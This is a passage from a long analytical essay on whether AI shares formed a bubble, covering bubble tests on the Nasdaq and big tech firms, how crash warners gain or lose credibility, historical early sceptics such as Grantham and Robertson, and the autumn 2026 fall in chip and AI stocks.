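Chen and colleagues then tried to remove the technology's effect from actual prices. They estimated how the Nasdaq had moved with investment in information technology, productivity and patents from 2006 to 2019, and used this relationship to predict its level from 2020 to 2025. The index was on average about 17% below the prediction, and the gap showed no explosive growth. The test statistic was −0.275, and even weak evidence of such growth required 1.810. When they applied the same method to the dot-com boom, a short explosive period remained,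 from December 1999 to March 2000, but the evidence for it was weak and disappeared when they changed the years used for the estimate.

The reassuring result for AI shares depends less on the adjustment than it seems. Chen and colleagues also ran the standard test on the Nasdaq without removing anything, and it showed no bubble between 2020 and 2025 either, so there was no false alarm for the adjustment to correct in the index.

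The adjustment also has a serious weakness, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A boom in share prices encourages companies to spend more on technology, and the method then treats that spending as a reason for high prices. A 10% increase in technology investment justifies a share price about 4% higher in the relationship estimated from 1975 to 1990, and 23% higher in the one estimated from 2006 to 2019. If companies are building too many data centres, the later relationship will count the excess as fundamental value. Chen and colleagues therefore say that their result limits how much explosive growth remains after the adjustment, but does not prove that speculation is absent. Their data also end before the fall in AI shares in autumn 2026.

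The table compares results for the Nasdaq and the seven companies. Its columns show the 2025 study by Basele and colleagues, the version that allows for changing volatility, and the tests by Chen and colleagues before and after their adjustment. For single companies, the adjustment used revenue and research spending per share.

| | Basele and colleagues' test, December 2022 to January 2025 | Test allowing for volatility | Standard test | After technology adjustment |
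|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq | Bubble | None since 2020 | None since 2020 | None since 2020 |
| Nvidia | Bubble | 2023 to 2024 | Bubble | None |
| Alphabet | Bubble | From October 2025 | Bubble | None |
| Microsoft | Bubble | None | Bubble | None |
| Amazon | Bubble | None | None | None |
| Meta | Bubble | Brief | None | None |
| Tesla | Bubble | 2020 to 2021 | Bubble | Bubble |
| Apple | None | None | None | Bubble |

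Only Tesla tests positive for a bubble in every column, though not always in the same years. Apple tests positive only after the researchers remove its technology fundamentals. Revenue and research spending explained only 41% of the variation in Apple's share price before 2020, so its positive result probably reflects a poor estimate of its fundamental value rather than a bubble.

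## Why repeated warnings lose credibility before a crash

Statistical tests give conflicting results even for Nvidia, so most investors end up deciding whom to believe. That decision gets harder each year that someone repeats a warning and prices keep rising. Listeners tend to dismiss the warner during those years, then treat him as a prophet after the crash. A short calculation shows how much trust he should lose while prices rise, and how much of it a crash should restore.

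### What four quiet years should do to trust

Suppose the chance of a crash each year is 25% when a good forecaster warns of one, but only 5% when a poor forecaster does. A listener doesn't know which kind she is hearing, so she starts at even odds.

A year without a crash has a probability of 75% if the warner is good and 95% if he is poor. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs, each quiet year therefore multiplies the odds that he is good by 0.75/0.95, or about 0.79. Four quiet years reduce even odds to 0.39 to 1, a probability of 28%. A crash in the fifth year would then raise the odds fivefold to 1.94 to 1, a probability of 66%, because a crash is five times as likely after a good warner's alarm as after a poor one's.

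| Quiet years so far | Belief that the warner is good | Chance of a crash next year | Belief if that crash comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 15% | 83% |
| 2 | 38% | 13% | 76% |
| 4 | 28% | 11% | 66% |
| 5 | 23% | 10% | 61% |
| 7 | 16% | 8% | 49% |

If a crash comes after seven quiet years, the listener still trusts the warner slightly less than she did at the start. But she should not be too sure that he is bad at his job, because even a good warner has a 32% chance of four quiet years in a row.

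A listener can lose trust in a warner without ignoring the danger. Suppose shares return 10% in a quiet year and lose 50% in a crash, while cash earns 4%. Shares do better on average only if the chance of a crash that year is below 10%. In that case, the listener should stay in cash for five years and return to shares if no crash has come by then. With about one good warner in four, she would return to shares before the crash came.

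Years without a crash damage a warner's credibility most when he said one would come soon. If the chance of a crash is 5% a year when he is wrong, and readers start out 50% confident that he is right, the effect of four quiet years depends on the chance he gave. If he put it at 50% a year, their confidence falls to 7%. If he put it at 10% a year, it falls only to 45%. Someone who says that a crash will come eventually loses almost no credibility during quiet years, but he also gains very little when it comes, because even at 5% a year there is a 64% chance of at least one crash within 20 years.

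### How people respond to false alarms about the weather

This is how listeners should react. Tornado warnings provide better evidence of how people do react, because they are frequent and everyone can check within an hour or so whether they were right. About three quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that tornadoes killed and injured more people in places where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. Expected deaths were between 12% and 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher. *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor and colleagues, 2015) found that people in counties with higher false alarm rates were less likely to protect themselves. But a county's actual rate did not predict what people believed the rate to be, so it is unclear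 how it affected their behaviour.

Other studies found little or no effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) surveyed more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that neither the number of warnings in a county nor its share of false alarms predicted whether people took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were more likely to take shelter. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998), a study conducted after two hurricanes in 1996, found that earlier false alarms had little influence on whether people evacuated.

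False alarms about the weather therefore probably have a real but modest effect, and the effect may be larger in markets. Sheltering from a tornado that never comes takes perhaps half an hour, but selling shares because of a false alarm can mean missing years of gains and watching the neighbours make them. Tornado warnings also come with a place and an expiry time, which most warnings about bubbles lack.

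### Warnings that cannot fail

Fortune (2026) reported in April that Jeremy Grantham of GMO saw a "slim to none" chance that the AI bubble would never burst. This forecast is much harder to test than a 25% chance of a crash each year, though it sounds more definite, because a year without a crash can't contradict it. Even a crash in AI shares in 2035 would be little evidence of Grantham's good judgement, because a crash at some point in those nine years was quite likely anyway.

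Forecasters can also warn of a fall without saying how large it will be. Shares often drop 10% and fairly often drop 20%, so a forecaster who predicts a "correction" or "trouble ahead" seldom waits long for a drop that fits.

In autumn 2022 Bloomberg put the chance of an American recession within 12 months at 100%. Ten months later Scott Sumner reminded readers of this on Econlib and promised never to let Bloomberg forget it. No recession came. Bloomberg deserved the mockery for the 100%, but its readers could at least see that the forecast was wrong. If critics remember only the forecasts they can check, forecasters have a good reason to stop making forecasts that can be checked.

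People who warn of a bubble without saying when it will burst still lose listeners, because many investors take "bubble" to mean that prices will fall soon. If prices haven't fallen after three years, those investors feel misled.

### Three investors who were early

Professional investors who stay out of a boom can lose clients as well as credibility. Julian Robertson started his Tiger hedge funds in May 1980 with $8.8 million, and by August 1998 they held $21 billion. He bought shares he thought cheap, bet against ones he thought expensive, and refused to join the internet boom. By March 2000 his funds were down to $6 billion, according to Fortune (2022).

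In a letter of 30 March 2000, printed by CNNMoney, Robertson told investors he was closing the funds. Investors had withdrawn $7.7 billion, about half of the decline. He agreed that the internet was changing the world, but called the craze for technology shares a "Ponzi pyramid destined for collapse". He said he had no advantage in predicting when it would end and saw no sign that it would be soon, although the Nasdaq had peaked 20 days earlier.

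A bad bet on the Japanese yen in 1998 had already driven investors away from Tiger, so the firm was not punished only for doubting technology shares too early. Withdrawals continued as technology shares soared. In October 1999 Tiger raised the notice period for withdrawals from three months to six, but Brunnermeier and Nagel calculate that its offshore fund still lost about a quarter of its assets to withdrawals in the last three months of the year.

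Tony Dye, chief investment officer of Phillips & Drew, one of Britain's biggest fund managers, began warning that shares were too expensive in 1995, as the FTSE 100 index of large British companies approached 4,000. According to The Independent's *Tony Dye* (2008), he had moved large sums of clients' money into cash by 1996, and by 1999 the firm's performance ranked 66th out of 67. An obituary quoted in *Tony Dye RIP* says his clients missed £8.5 billion in gains. The money Phillips & Drew managed fell from £60 billion to less than £35 billion, and the firm removed him around the end of February 2000.

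The Irish Times' *Fickle market means 'bear' forecast could be right or very wrong* says that Dye left almost exactly at the market's peak, but the FTSE 100 had peaked two months earlier at 6,930, 73% above 4,000. By March 2003 it had dropped to 3,287. An investor who put £100 into cash when the index was at 4,000 would have had roughly £125 at the peak, compared with about £195 in shares with dividends. At the low, the cash would have been worth about £145 and the shares about £100. Dye's advice therefore worked for anyone who could wait about seven years, but many of his clients had left long before then.

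GMO sold early and survived. MoneyWeek's *Jeremy Grantham on long-term investing in a short-term market* quotes Grantham as saying the firm began to sell American shares at the end of 1997, when the price-earnings ratio reached 21, the same as at the 1929 peak. The ratio later rose to 35. GMO was two to three years too early by Grantham's own account and lost 40% of its clients, according to Top1000funds' *GMO's Grantham bets against irrational markets* (2012). Its assets fell from $31 billion in 1998 to $20 billion in 2001, according to Institutional Investor's *Jeremy Grantham*.

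Grantham blames "career risk", the danger that a manager who is right too early will lose their job. In 1998 and 1999 he asked about 1,100 investment professionals whether the price-earnings ratio of American shares, then between 28 and 35, would go back to 17. Only seven said no, he recalls in InvestmentNews' *Grantham*, and everyone he asked agreed that such a fall would guarantee a major bear market. He takes this as proof that they privately expected a crash while their firms reassured clients. That goes a little too far, since an investor can expect the ratio to fall eventually and still think shares are worth owning this year.

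### Sceptics who wait for one another

If being early is so costly, a sensible sceptic may hold shares he thinks are overpriced. In *Bubbles and Crashes*, Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003) built a model in which such decisions keep a bubble going even though the sceptics together have enough money to end it.

In the model, share prices rise quickly, at first for good reasons. At some unknown moment they pass fundamental value, but enthusiastic buyers keep pushing them up at the same rate. Sceptics notice this one after another, and none knows whether he is among the first or the last. One sceptic can't bring prices down by selling, but the bubble bursts once a certain fraction of them have sold.

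A sceptic who has noticed must decide how long to stay. Let g be the yearly growth of the price, r the interest on cash, β the part of the price that would vanish in a crash, and h the yearly chance of a crash as he sees it. Holding on earns an extra g − r and risks an average loss of h × β. He should sell when

h > (g − r) / β.

If the price grows by 30% a year, cash pays 5%, and half the price is bubble, an investor should hold until he thinks the chance of a crash is above 50% a year. If the bubble is smaller, he has even less reason to sell. Everyone therefore waits for a while after noticing the bubble, and knowing that others are waiting too makes selling seem even less urgent.

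The table applies their formula to these growth rates, on the assumptions that half the sceptics must sell to burst the bubble and that prices take ten years on average to rise above fundamental value.

| Time until every sceptic has noticed | How long each waits after noticing | Bubble's share of the price when it bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1 month | 24% |
| 4 years | 5 months | 45% |
| 6 years | 14 months | 65% |
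| 8 years | Almost 3 years | 82% |

The further apart in time the sceptics discover the bubble, the longer it lasts and the larger it gets. In the last row, half of them know about it after four years, but it lasts almost three more.

A warning can lose its force even among people who agree with it. Public news can help sceptics to sell at the same moment, even if it contains nothing new about the companies. If the price then recovers, those who sold learn that too few others had noticed the shares were overpriced, and they buy back. Another price fall soon afterwards is less likely to persuade them to sell. A prominent warning could work in the same way. American shares recovered most of their losses within a day of Alan Greenspan's question in December 1996, so any sceptic would have concluded that it was too soon to sell.

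Abreu and Brunnermeier assume that a bubble exists and that the sceptics are right about it, so their model can't show that any real boom was a bubble. But unlike the efficient-market view, it predicts that well-informed investors will own overpriced shares while prices rise.

This fits the large technology holdings that Brunnermeier and Nagel found in the quarterly reports of 53 hedge-fund managers. In the third quarter of 1999 alone, the managers raised the most expensive Nasdaq technology shares from 16% to 29% of their share portfolios. In March 2000 the figure was 31%, while these shares made up 21% of the whole market. The reports leave out short sales, so Brunnermeier and Nagel also studied the funds' returns and found that short positions had not cancelled out these holdings.

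The managers also timed their selling well. They owned 0.54% of the typical technology company one quarter before its shares peaked and 0.40% by the end of the peak quarter. Their technology shares beat comparable ones by about 4.5% over the following quarter, though that average covers only 12 quarters. *Who Drove and Burst the Tech Bubble?* (2011) found a similar pattern among a wider group of investors. Hedge funds bought technology shares most aggressively before March 2000, and institutions then sold widely while individuals bought more.

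Buying into the boom was dangerous too. Stanley Druckenmiller, who ran George Soros's Quantum fund, bet against internet shares too early, in the spring of 1999. Soros's firm then raised its technology holdings from under 20% of its shares to about 60% in a single quarter. New money came in, but the fund lost heavily when technology shares fell. "We thought it was the eighth inning, and it was the ninth," said Druckenmiller, who resigned in April 2000.

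### Why the famous forecasters are often the worse ones

According to Scientific American, the economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that "Wall Street indexes predicted nine out of the last five recessions". Anyone who looked only at the five recessions would think the stock market forecast recessions perfectly.

Judging forecasters only on disasters can favour one who deliberately exaggerates. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, simulated 10,000 outcomes and compared two forecasters. The first made the best possible use of the available information. The second had the same information but always added 2.5 to the forecast. Over all outcomes, the first forecaster's average error was 0.64 and the second's was 2.51. On the highest 5% of outcomes, however, the second did better, with an error of 1.16 against 1.35. Collecting everything a person predicted,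 and then checking what happened, avoids this bias.

The management researchers Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang studied economists' forecasts of interest rates and inflation in the Wall Street Journal. The forecasters who had correctly called extreme outcomes were worse than average over the whole period. Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky* gives the example of Sung Won Sohn, one of the few to predict high inflation when most expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a jeans manufacturer who couldn't keep up with demand for his $250 jeans. In the two previous surveys, Sohn had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

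Suppose 20 out of 100 forecasters are reckless and predict something extreme half the time, whatever the evidence. The other 80 are careful and catch only 5% of extreme events in advance. When an extreme event occurs, 10 reckless forecasters and 4 careful ones will have predicted it. If newspapers interview everyone who predicted it, 71% of the people they interview will be reckless.

Daily Speculations, an investors' website, objects that the Wall Street Journal data cover only mid-2002 to mid-2005. That is a short period, but *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, the paper that uses the data, also reports two laboratory experiments with the same result. Neither the data nor the experiments involve stock market crashes, but the reasoning applies wherever reckless forecasters make more extreme predictions than careful ones, so someone who correctly predicted one crash and nothing else might be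 either reckless or careful.

### Jeremy Grantham's record

Grantham's record is a good test because he has given many warnings over 40 years. Fortune (2022) says he has been right often enough to lend weight to his predictions, but that some analysts call him a "permabear", someone who is always pessimistic. The table shows how five of his warnings about American shares turned out. Returns include dividends and cover the five years after each warning, except for the last three warnings, where they run to the end of 2025.

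| Warning | S&P 500 at the time | Lowest point in the period | Return on shares | Return on short-term government bills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 1997 | 970 | 20% below | −3% | +23% |
| September 2007 | About 1,500 | 55% below | +6% | +3% |
| January 2021 | 3,727 | 4% below | +97% | +17% |
| August 2022 | 3,955 | 10% below | +82% | +17% |
| July 2023 | 4,447 | 7% below | +59% | +13% |

His 1997 warning looks good five years on, although he lost clients over it. His 2007 warning was much better timed. He predicted that the American housing market would break and that profits and shares would fall, and the investment bank Bear Stearns collapsed six months later.

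In January 2021 Grantham guessed that the boom would end by early summer at the latest. The S&P 500 rose until the following January, so this was a false alarm, although many of the most speculative shares had already collapsed. In August 2022 he still thought the "superbubble" had not burst (Daniel, 2022, in Fortune). The index fell another 10% by October, but by the end of 2025 it was 73% higher than when he spoke. He had also warned about American house prices in May 2022 (Fortune, 2022), but they dipped only slightly and then reached new highs.

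His best call was about emerging markets. His quarterly letter of 15 July 2008 began "Abandon ship", and the emerging-market index fell 50% in four months. He says in Excess Returns' *Full Transcript* that GMO bought back its holdings around October. The warning was specific about what to sell and when, and GMO changed its view as prices fell. In March 2009, within days of the market's low, he also urged investors to buy shares again, which a permabear would not have done.

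Grantham had also been early in Japan, where he identified a bubble in 1986, three years before the peak, when the Nikkei index still had about 100% to rise. In the Barron's article *Even Permabears Have Portfolios. Where Jeremy Grantham Sees Value Now*, he recalls thinking "this has to be the year" when Japanese shares reached 50 times profit, but they went on to reach 65 times.

Grantham's record suggests that he is good at recognising expensive markets and choosing cheaper ones, but poor at predicting when expensive ones will fall. GMO's emerging-markets fund returned about 70% in the year to May 2026, compared with roughly 25% for the S&P 500, according to Fortune (2026). Following his warnings about American shares since 2021 has so far cost investors a lot if they moved into cash, and much less if they bought what he thought was cheap. In January 2026 he at least named the signs he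 expected at a major peak, such as a collapse of the most speculative shares, and said they had not yet appeared.

### What keeps a warner credible

People who warn of a crash can avoid most of these problems by stating a probability, a size and a period. "There is a 25% chance that the Nasdaq will fall by 40% within a year" is less exciting than "bubble", but a quiet year doesn't refute it. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the crash happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Over four quiet years and one crash year, someone who said 25% every year averages 0.16 and someone who said 5% averages 0.18. Someone who said 100% every year averages 0.80, even though he predicted the crash.

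If he thinks the danger grows as prices rise, he can publish rising probabilities in advance too. Suppose he gives a 10% chance of a crash in the first year, then 15%, 20%, 25% and 30% in the next four. After four quiet years, the listener who started at even odds still gives him a 36% chance of being right, compared with 28% for the warner who said 25% every year. If the crash comes in the fifth year, her belief in him rises to 77%. But he gets this benefit only if he wrote the numbers down beforehand, because anyone can say after each quiet year that the risk has gone up.

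Someone other than the forecaster should keep a record of the forecasts, including the misses. The psychologist Philip Tetlock did this for 20 years with 284 political and economic experts. He made them state specific probabilities so he could separate skill from luck, and collected 82,361 forecasts. *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that most of the experts did very badly, and that neither experience nor specialist knowledge helped.

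Nobody can make that many forecasts about crashes in a single market. In the example of the good and poor warners, listeners would need about 13 yearly forecasts on average to be 95% sure that a good warner was good. A warner can shorten the wait by also making forecasts that can be checked sooner, such as which companies will run out of cash within a year, as Barron's did for 207 internet companies in March 2000. Success with those wouldn't prove that he can time a crash, but it would give listeners some evidence of his judgement before they had to decide whether to sell.

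## AI shares from 2023 to December 2026: the warnings, the rise and the fall

Few of the people who warned about AI shares gave a probability, a size and a period. Their warnings are dated, so readers can compare them with later prices, but the comparison is still provisional. On 4 December 2026 even the warnings of June 2024 were only two and a half years old, so none of them has a five-year return yet.

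The boom began after OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Nvidia's shares ended that year at $14.61, adjusted for a later split. They peaked on 6 October 2026 at about $239, judging by their later falls, more than sixteen times as high. Other chip makers' shares also rose sharply. The PHLX Semiconductor Index, which tracks 30 chip companies, ended 2025 at 7,083, according to EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Sector Index Retains 35.9% 2026 Gain After Dec. 2 Drop* (2026). It had more than doubled by 22 June 2026, when it closed at a record 14,635, according to Ehsan's *Chip Stocks Plunge as the SOX Falls 6.4%* (2026).

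### Could AI revenue pay for the chips?

In *AI's $600B Question*, published on 20 June 2024, David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated how much customers would have to spend on AI each year to justify Nvidia's chip sales. He started with Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year. He doubled this because chips make up only about half the cost of a data centre, and doubled it again because the companies that buy the computing power need a profit margin. The result was $600 billion a year, many times what AI companies were then earning.

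EconoTimes puts Nvidia's data-centre revenue at $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, or about $430 billion a year. At that rate, Cahn's method requires about $1.7 trillion a year from AI customers. At the end of November, OpenAI's revenue was running at $50 billion a year.

Cahn's method overstates the problem while spending is growing quickly, because it charges the whole cost of the equipment to the year in which companies buy it. Suppose the equipment lasts five years and spending doubles every year. This year's revenue then has to cover a fifth of what companies spent on equipment in each of the last five years, including this one, which comes to 39% of this year's spending (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + 1/16, divided by 5). The required revenue is about $670 billion, and it reaches the full $1.7 trillion only after spending has stayed at its current level for some years. Even the lower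 figure is far above what OpenAI and its competitors seem to earn.

Five days after Cahn's article, Goldman Sachs published *Gen AI: Too Much Spend, Too Little Benefit?* Jim Covello, the bank's head of share research, doubted that AI could solve problems valuable enough to repay about $1 trillion of planned investment. The economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise American output by only about 1% over ten years. Joseph Briggs, a Goldman economist, estimated 6% in the same report, so the doubts did not represent the view of the whole bank.

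Covello also said that bubbles can take a long time to burst. Despite his warning about the investment in AI, he recommended that investors keep their shares in the companies supplying AI equipment, including Nvidia, and for two years this was excellent advice.

An investor who ignored Covello's advice and sold Nvidia when Cahn's article appeared received $131 a share, and could have bought the stock back for 28% less when it dropped to $94 in April 2025. But the whole market fell that month because of President Trump's tariffs, which neither Cahn nor Goldman had warned about.

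### The warnings of 2025 and 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters in August 2025 that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI. He compared the mood to the internet boom, when clever people had become too excited about "a kernel of truth". He expected some people to lose, and others to make, a phenomenal amount of money. In the same conversation he said that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars on data centres. He was speaking against his own interest, which gives his remark some weight, but he did not identify any price as too high.

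On 8 October 2025 the Bank of England's financial policy committee said that share valuations looked stretched, particularly for technology companies focused on AI, and that the risk of a sharp correction had increased. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), said the same day that valuations were heading towards the levels of the internet boom. Neither gave a probability or a date, but their job is to make banks and governments prepare for a fall, which they can do without knowing when it will come.

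Six days later Bank of America published its monthly survey of fund managers, in which 54% said that AI shares were in a bubble. The same managers held less than 4% of their funds in cash, a low share. Abreu and Brunnermeier's model, in which sceptics wait for one another to sell, would predict this. But managers who think AI shares are overpriced may also hold little cash because they own other shares instead.

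In a January 2026 essay, Jeremy Grantham called the boom a bubble but noted that the usual signs of a final peak were missing. Chip shares then doubled in less than six months, so his point about the missing signs was at least as useful as his calling the boom a bubble.

According to European Central Bank research reported in August 2026, there was a risk of correction whether or not there was a bubble. This is probably the most practical position for a regulator. If banks need to prepare for a 40% fall either way, their preparations don't depend on whether prices are above fundamental value.

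### The case that there was no bubble

Some people thought that investors were underrating AI. On 10 January 2023 the economists Basil Halperin, Trevor Chow and Zachary Mazlish published an essay that used interest rates, rather than share prices, to judge whether investors expected powerful AI soon. People who expect to be much richer in 20 years have less reason to save today, and people who expect AI to kill them have even less. If investors expected either outcome soon, they would lend less, and real interest rates (interest minus inflation) would be high. Real interest rates were low, so either powerful AI was decades away or investors had failed to anticipate it.

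The essay's argument is unusually simple because it doesn't require forecasting any company's profits. Since it was published, the Nasdaq has more than doubled, and Nvidia's shares have risen almost ninefold even after their fall. The essay's own trade, a bet against long-term government bonds, also worked. The yield on ten-year American bonds rose from about 3.6% at the time of publication to 5.01% on 4 December 2026, and bond prices fall when yields rise. But Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) mentions high inflation and expensive fuel after the war with Iran, so the rise in yields may have had little to do with expectations about AI.

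In autumn 2025 the forecaster Peter Wildeford argued in *AI is probably not a bubble* that AI companies, unlike many dot-com firms, had real revenue, strong demand and believable ways to earn large profits. The evidence on revenue has mostly supported him. OpenAI's annualised revenue (its latest monthly figure multiplied by twelve) was about $20 billion at the end of 2025 and grew two and a half times in the next eleven months. On 4 December 2026 the Nasdaq was at 24,187, higher than in autumn 2025, when it never closed above 24,000.

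*The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) quotes the European Central Bank's finding that cash flow after investment turned negative in 2026 at most of the "hyperscalers", the giant American cloud companies. They are borrowing to cover the shortfall, and some of the debt is off their balance sheets. This weakens a defence that optimists often made in 2025, that the largest technology companies were paying for data centres out of their own profits, whereas the telecoms companies of 1999 had borrowed. The bank cites forecasts that the largest technology companies will invest a total of about $5.5 trillion by 2030.

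### Bubbles that leave something useful behind

Ben Thompson defended technology shares in 2015, but in *The Benefits of Bubbles*, published on 5 November 2025, he accepted that AI was a bubble and argued that it could still do good. Investors in the 1990s paid for far more fibre-optic cable than anybody needed. They lost their money, but the cable gave later internet companies cheap capacity. J. Bradford DeLong had made much the same argument in *Wired* in 2003, when many of the losses were recent.

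AI chips differ from the cable because they go out of date within a few years. Thompson puts more hope in chip factories and power stations. He also thinks a boom persuades many companies to invest at once in things that are useful only together and that no company would risk investing in alone.

A rough calculation shows how much an asset's lifespan matters. If half of a $100 investment in a data centre goes on chips that last five years, and half on buildings, cooling and power that last 20, about $38 of value remains after five years. The chips are worth nothing by then, and the rest has lost a quarter of its value. If AI customers don't arrive in that time, most of the money is gone. A $100 railway or cable network that lasts 40 years would still be worth about $88.

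Thompson and DeLong use "bubble" to mean a wave of investment that loses money for the people who financed it. This definition doesn't require anyone to have recognised beforehand that prices were too high. They argue, mainly to governments, against stopping the boom. Their argument gives shareholders no reason to keep their shares, since shareholders pay for the capacity that everyone else gets cheaply.

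Dean Baker, an economist who has argued for years that AI shares are overpriced, thinks the benefits are an illusion. In *The AI Bubble* (2026), he compares the boom to socialist planners pouring money into outdated factories, and says the damage grows the longer it lasts. He and Thompson could agree on every fact about share prices and still disagree about the benefits, because those depend on what people would otherwise have done with the money.

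### The judgements and the index levels

| Judgement | Date | S&P 500 | Nasdaq | Nasdaq on 4 December 2026, against that level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halperin, Chow and Mazlish: markets do not expect powerful AI soon | 10 January 2023 | 3,919 | 10,743 | +125% |
| Cahn: AI revenue is far too low | 20 June 2024 | 5,473 | 17,722 | +36% |
| Covello, for Goldman Sachs: too much spending | 25 June 2024 | 5,469 | 17,718 | +37% |
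| Altman: investors are overexcited | 15 August 2025 | 6,450 | 21,623 | +12% |
| Bank of England and IMF: valuations are stretched | 8 October 2025 | 6,754 | 23,043 | +5% |
| Fund managers: most see a bubble | 14 October 2025 | 6,644 | 22,522 | +7% |
| Thompson: a bubble, but a useful one | 5 November 2025 | 6,796 | 23,500 | +3% |
| Grantham: a bubble, without the signs of a final peak | January 2026 | About 6,900 | About 23,500 | +3% |

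After two months of falling prices, the Nasdaq was still higher than on any of these dates, but the figures for individual companies are very different.

### From 6 October to 4 December 2026

Between 6 October and 20 November 2026, Nvidia shares fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq 17.9% and the S&P 500 11.6% (Bomey, 2026, *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff*). The PHLX Semiconductor Index shows the sequence best, and its level for 6 October comes from EconoTimes' *PHLX Semiconductor Index Rises 1.6%, Still 14.4% Below Oct. 6 Close* (2026).

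| Close | Chip index | Against the June record | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | 14,635 | | Record |
| 6 October | 13,218 | −10% | Nvidia's peak |
| 16 October | 11,137 | −24% | Eight daily falls in a row |
| 13 November | 10,146 | −31% | Midterm elections, and the start of a scandal at Nvidia |
| 20 November | 8,409 | −43% | Anthropic's flotation, and news of an accounting inquiry at Nvidia |
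| 3 December | 10,002 | −32% | Partial recovery |
| 4 December | 9,362 | −36% | Report of weak revenue at OpenAI, and Nvidia's late accounts |

Investors had hoped that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI, would revive the market when it went public on 19 November. Its flotation was the largest ever. The shares sold for $83, reached $115.10 soon after trading began, and closed at $88.91 on 20 November. The Nasdaq lost 5.3% that day and 10% over the week, its worst week since 2020.

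The recovery began on Monday 23 November, when Nvidia's board brought back Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had resigned earlier that month. Chip shares lost most of that day's gain the next day (Ehsan, *Chip Stocks Just Pulled a Whipsaw*, 2026). They then rose more steadily, and the Nasdaq reached 24,800 on 1 December (Xinhua, *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December*, 2026).

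On 4 December the chip index fell another 6.4% and the Nasdaq 2.4%. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion, the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below the company's target. Nvidia also said it would file its quarterly accounts late. The S&P 500 closed at 7,297.

### How much of the fall was about AI?

Several things went wrong at once that autumn, and share prices alone don't show which of them caused the fall, but the dates help to separate them. The chip index lost 4,809 points between 6 October and 20 November. Of that loss, 43% came by 16 October, before Americans voted and before the scandal at Nvidia. Only 21% came in the four weeks that included both, and the remaining 36% came in the week of Anthropic's flotation.

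**Interest rates** are the most obvious cause unrelated to AI. The ten-year yield rose from about 4.1% in early October 2025 to 5.01% on 4 December 2026. In the constant-growth formula, raising the required return from 8% to 8.9% cuts the value of the $1-dividend share by 23% if its dividend grows 5% a year, but by only 13% if it grows 2%. Higher rates should therefore hurt AI shares more than others.

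If higher interest rates caused the fall in AI shares, though, other shares should not have risen. James Mackintosh notes in his Wall Street Journal column that healthcare shares had gained 24% since late April. On 4 December, the yield fell slightly after a weak jobs report, and the Associated Press reported that more shares in the S&P 500 were rising than falling an hour before the close. AI shares still dropped, so interest rates don't explain that day's fall, though they may explain part of the decline over the year.

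**The votes against data centres** took place on 3 November. Bomey describes overwhelming support for moratoriums on building them, and two days later the chip index lost 12.25%. *The Beginning of the End for the AI Bubble?* (Baker, 2026) records how individual shares moved that week. CoreWeave, which buys AI chips and rents them out, fell 15.4% and the memory-chip maker Micron 22%, while Amazon rose 7.9% and Microsoft 1.7%. These moves fit a belief among investors that companies would build fewer data centres, which would hurt suppliers but save the largest builders money. If investors had instead decided that AI was worthless, Amazon and Microsoft should have fallen too.

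That distinction disappeared two weeks later. In the week to 20 November Alphabet lost 10.3%, Microsoft 7.5%, Amazon 7.4% and Meta 12.6%.

The trouble at Nvidia began in early November, when Huang admitted an affair. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) says American officials accuse the woman involved of having ties to Chinese intelligence. Reuters then reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, was examining Nvidia's accounting. On 4 December Nvidia admitted a material weakness in its financial controls and missed a quarterly deadline for the first time since 2006, according to Inquisitr's *Nvidia delays quarterly report over Jensen Huang probe, shares fall 7.8%* (2026).

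Nvidia's shares fell 47.5% in the six weeks to 20 November, while the chip index fell 36.4%. The difference of 11 points, a little under a quarter of Nvidia's fall, is a crude estimate of how much was specific to the company. It may be too low, since the scandal probably hurt other chip shares too.

The accounting inquiry is hard to separate from doubts about AI profits. *Nvidia is Melting Down and Other News* (Baker, 2026) draws on Wall Street Journal reporting that Nvidia had bought stakes in many of its customers, lent them money and guaranteed their loans. If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a young company that then buys $10 billion of its chips, Nvidia reports $10 billion of revenue but has received only its own money back, along with shares whose value depends on the boom continuing. If much of Nvidia's revenue came about this way, its sales are weaker evidence of demand for AI than they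 appear.

The reaction to the news about OpenAI is the clearest case of doubt about AI profits. Companies that depend on OpenAI fell sharply. Oracle lost 9% on 4 December, and SoftBank, an early investor in OpenAI, went from a gain of 15% to a loss of 7% in one day in Tokyo. But Anthropic rose by more than 4% to a new high, its seventh daily rise in a row, according to *美股AI产业链，再遭抛售！* (2026), a report in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The same report attributes OpenAI's stalled revenue largely to the lukewarm reception of its latest model. Investors seem to have expected OpenAI's customers to go to a competitor. If they had thought that nobody would pay for advanced AI, they would have sold Anthropic first.

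### Krugman's verdict

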